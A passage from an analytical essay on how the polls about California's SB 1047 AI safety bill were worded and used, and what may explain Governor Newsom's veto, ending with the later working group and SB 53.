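The Chamber poll and the Joint poll again seem to conflict on whether California should act at all. In the Chamber poll, 51% thought policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal level, and 25% at the state level. In the Joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. A voter who preferred a national law but would accept a state one while Congress did nothing could consistently choose the federal option in the Chamber poll and California in the Joint poll. OpenAI's objection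 to SB 1047 relied on the preference for a national law. Newsom could not pass a federal law, so the Joint poll's question was closer to the decision he faced.

### Why 62% and 70% do not measure the effect of the wording

Support in the Joint poll was 8 points lower than in AIPI's late-August poll. The margin of error on that difference is √(3.5² + 4.2²), or about 5.5 points, so sampling chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The polls differed in more than their wording, so the gap does not show that AIPI's wording added 8 points to support.

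The Joint poll surveyed likely voters, while the accounts of the late-August poll refer only to California voters. In the several weeks between the two polls, the legislature sent the bill to Newsom and both sides kept campaigning. Any of these changes could have raised or lowered support. To isolate the effect of the wording, AIPI would have had to split its September sample between the old question and the new one.

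Using the 70% poll for comparison also makes the drop look larger. The Joint poll's 62% lies between AIPI's July and early-August results of 59% and 65%, and sampling error could explain its difference from either. Among people who took a side, 71% supported the bill in the Joint poll, close to the share in both earlier polls. Replacing AIPI's description with one that a critic had helped write may have reduced support somewhat, but not by anything close to the 34 points between the Joint poll and the Chamber's 28%.

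## Did the poll affect Governor Newsom's decision?

AIPI wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it a month after the group published its late-August poll. There is no public evidence that the poll influenced him. He did not mention polling in his veto message or in his reported remarks on the bill, and the main press accounts of his decision do not describe it as a factor.

### Who used the 70% figure

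AIPI's question about blaming Newsom was aimed at the governor, but the poll's first audience was the Assembly. On the morning of 28 August, Gardiner and Korte wrote in Politico's California Playbook that both camps were "brandishing divergent polls" to influence Assembly members before the floor vote. They described the Chamber and AIPI results and noted what each group of respondents had heard about the bill, without judging which question was fairer. The Assembly passed the bill that day by about three to one, and a survey published that morning could have changed few votes. The Senate had approved an earlier version in May, before AIPI's first California poll on the bill.

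The 70% figure then played little part in the campaign. When the bill went to Newsom, Senator Scott Wiener's office said polls had repeatedly shown support for it, but didn't name any. The office added that tech workers were "even more likely" than the general public to back the bill. That claim probably came from AIPI's July poll, which could not establish it. Wiener's office repeated both claims after the veto in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

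Other supporters cited higher numbers. *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi's open letter to the House Democrats who opposed SB 1047, said that 77% of likely California voters supported the bill. Gandhi wrote the letter for Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, shortly before AIPI's 70% poll came out, but AIPI's two earlier results, both lower than 77%, were already available. The 70% result was also available by 18 September, when another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, published *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). It cited 80% support nationally, 77% in California and 75% among the state's Latino voters, but not AIPI's 70%.

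Press coverage followed a similar pattern. Fortune's report on the veto, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), cited the national poll. The Guardian's October article cited the national poll, the Joint poll and AIPI's early-August results on individual provisions. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which gives the supporters' account, relied on the Joint poll and implied that it had helped the bill pass the legislature, but AIPI conducted that poll two weeks after the final vote.

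### The polls behind 77% and 80%

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the poll that found 77% support, according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports interviews with 800 likely November voters between 18 and 22 May, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The firm selected them from the official voter file and contacted them by phone, email and text. The file is a better starting point than AIPI's web panels because it lists only registered voters.

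The question was less balanced than AIPI's and mentioned no costs or objections. Respondents read that companies building the most powerful new AI systems would have to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, for example by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents, and 55% of all respondents were strongly in favour. Support among all respondents rose from 77% to 82% after they heard more about the bill's main provisions. The firm's memo reports no result from voters who had heard the case against the bill, so the rise does not show that support would have survived criticism.

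Economic Security Project Action commissioned the national survey from YouGov, which questioned 1,136 registered voters online from 11 to 13 September. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows that YouGov told respondents the California bill could have national effects, then repeated Binder's description almost word for word. In the survey, 78% were in favour, 12% were opposed and 10% were unsure. The result was similar to Binder's, as the press release said, but two polls that give people the same favourable description are likely to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence of how voters would respond to a balanced one.

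The 80% in the press release came from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. YouGov's results list no "not sure" answer, and all 1,136 respondents chose a side. AIPI's July question on signing did offer "not sure", and a third of respondents chose it. Excluding them raises the share who favoured signing from 52% to 79%, and the share who favoured a veto from 14% to 21%. The two polls differed in other ways, so the close match with 80% is partly luck, but the missing option could explain most of the gap between 52% and 80%.

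### The other pressures on Newsom

Leading members of Newsom's party had criticized SB 1047 before AIPI released its late-August poll. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) describes a letter that eight House Democrats, led by Zoe Lofgren, sent him on 15 August. They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as deepfakes. They also warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy".

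Nancy Pelosi followed the next day with a statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). The American Prospect could find no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill. Some observers suspected that she wanted to weaken Wiener, who might run against her daughter to succeed her in Congress. In an interview with KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, Pelosi denied that elections had anything to do with her opposition.

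The industry had good access to the governor. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in violation of the state's Covid rules, and the startup incubator Y Combinator hired another lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on state lobbying over SB 1047 and dozens of other measures. More than half a dozen tech executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall, including Ron Conway, who opposed the bill.

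The bill also had influential supporters. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom, and on 24 September more than 125 Hollywood figures, some of whom had supported him in the past, published a letter asking him to sign it. In *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, Lovely (2024) suggested that the decision might come down to "raw power politics".

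At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in mid-September, Newsom said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and wanted to separate AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones. He also described standing backstage while two experts argued over whether he should sign, and said the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, but he was talking about the people who lobbied him, not about voters.

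### Newsom's stated reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected first to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that SB 1047 did not consider how an AI system was used, and would apply strict standards even to a large system's basic functions, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

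Newsom agreed with much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be justified. He disagreed on this last point with OpenAI and with Lofgren, who welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) but repeated that AI safety was a federal matter.

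Newsom did not mention polls or public opinion in his veto message. This proves little about whether the poll affected his decision, because a governor vetoing a bill with majority support has no reason to point out its popularity.

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe his first reason. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog that a bill covering smaller models would have been more likely to be vetoed, and noted that Newsom had been worrying about the bill's effect on small developers only weeks earlier. Wiener said that the governor's office had raised none of these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. The second reason is easier to believe, since Newsom had just signed 17 AI bills, many of them about particular uses such as deepfakes. Dean Ball thought at least part of the veto message was sincere.

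### Why veto a bill that polled well?

Low salience is one likely explanation. Voters may favour a bill when a pollster describes it but not care enough to reward or punish a politician over it. Nearly half of AIPI's July respondents said the bill would not affect their vote for state representatives. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and 7,000 signatures on a petition. Those figures indicate an organised campaign, but not a mass movement in a state with about 22 million registered voters. Newsom was also in his final term as governor, so voters could punish him only if he ran for another office.

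The organised opposition, by contrast, could affect Newsom immediately. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that he was unlikely to sign a bill with so much local opposition, especially from an industry the state depends on for income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, said he risked angering tech donors before a possible presidential run. The lobbying and donations are on record, but neither woman claimed inside knowledge of his reasoning. He also did not always side with the industry, and that year he signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of tech trade groups.

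Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, offered a less cynical explanation in KQED's *California Blinks*. Officials who could not judge the bill's technical effects may have heard many people in the industry call it dangerous and decided that a veto was safer. If so, a poll could not have reassured them, because voters could not predict any better how the bill would affect AI development.

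Newsom's policy objections may also have been genuine, and the AIPI poll did not address them. AIPI asked voters about safety tests and liability, principles that he largely accepted, and its description of the bill did not mention the size threshold that he rejected. Someone could agree with the 70% and still want a different bill. The veto also left some liability in place. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) explains that existing negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care that their products did not harm others.

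Distrust of advocates' polls is the explanation with the least evidence. There is no sign that Newsom distrusted the polls or studied any of them, though opponents dismissed them as biased and the Chamber poll's conflicting result offered a reason to ignore them. Ball's involvement in the Joint poll addressed much of the complaint about bias, and Newsom still vetoed the bill two weeks after that poll's interviews.

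The most plausible account, inferred from Newsom's public remarks and political position, is that he had real doubts about the bill, that powerful people he knew encouraged them, and that he expected voters to forgive a veto. If public support influenced him, it may have affected how he rejected the bill, since he endorsed its aims and promised to work on a replacement.

### The working group and SB 53

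On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help California develop rules for advanced AI. His office named Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California doubted that the effort would produce anything meaningful. Li replied that it would be odd to design safeguards without the people building AI.

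The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach of "trust, but verify". Wiener drew on it for SB 53, a narrower bill that concentrated on disclosure. According to a release from Wiener's office, large companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. The bill also protected whistleblowers. Newsom signed it in late September 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Like SB 1047, SB 53 placed its main duties on large companies, so a focus on the biggest developers was evidently not enough on its own to make him reject a bill.

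In June 2026, AIPI ran a national survey that made voters choose between named alternatives. That choice is closer to the one Newsom faced in 2024, when he could reject SB 1047 and still promise a different AI law.
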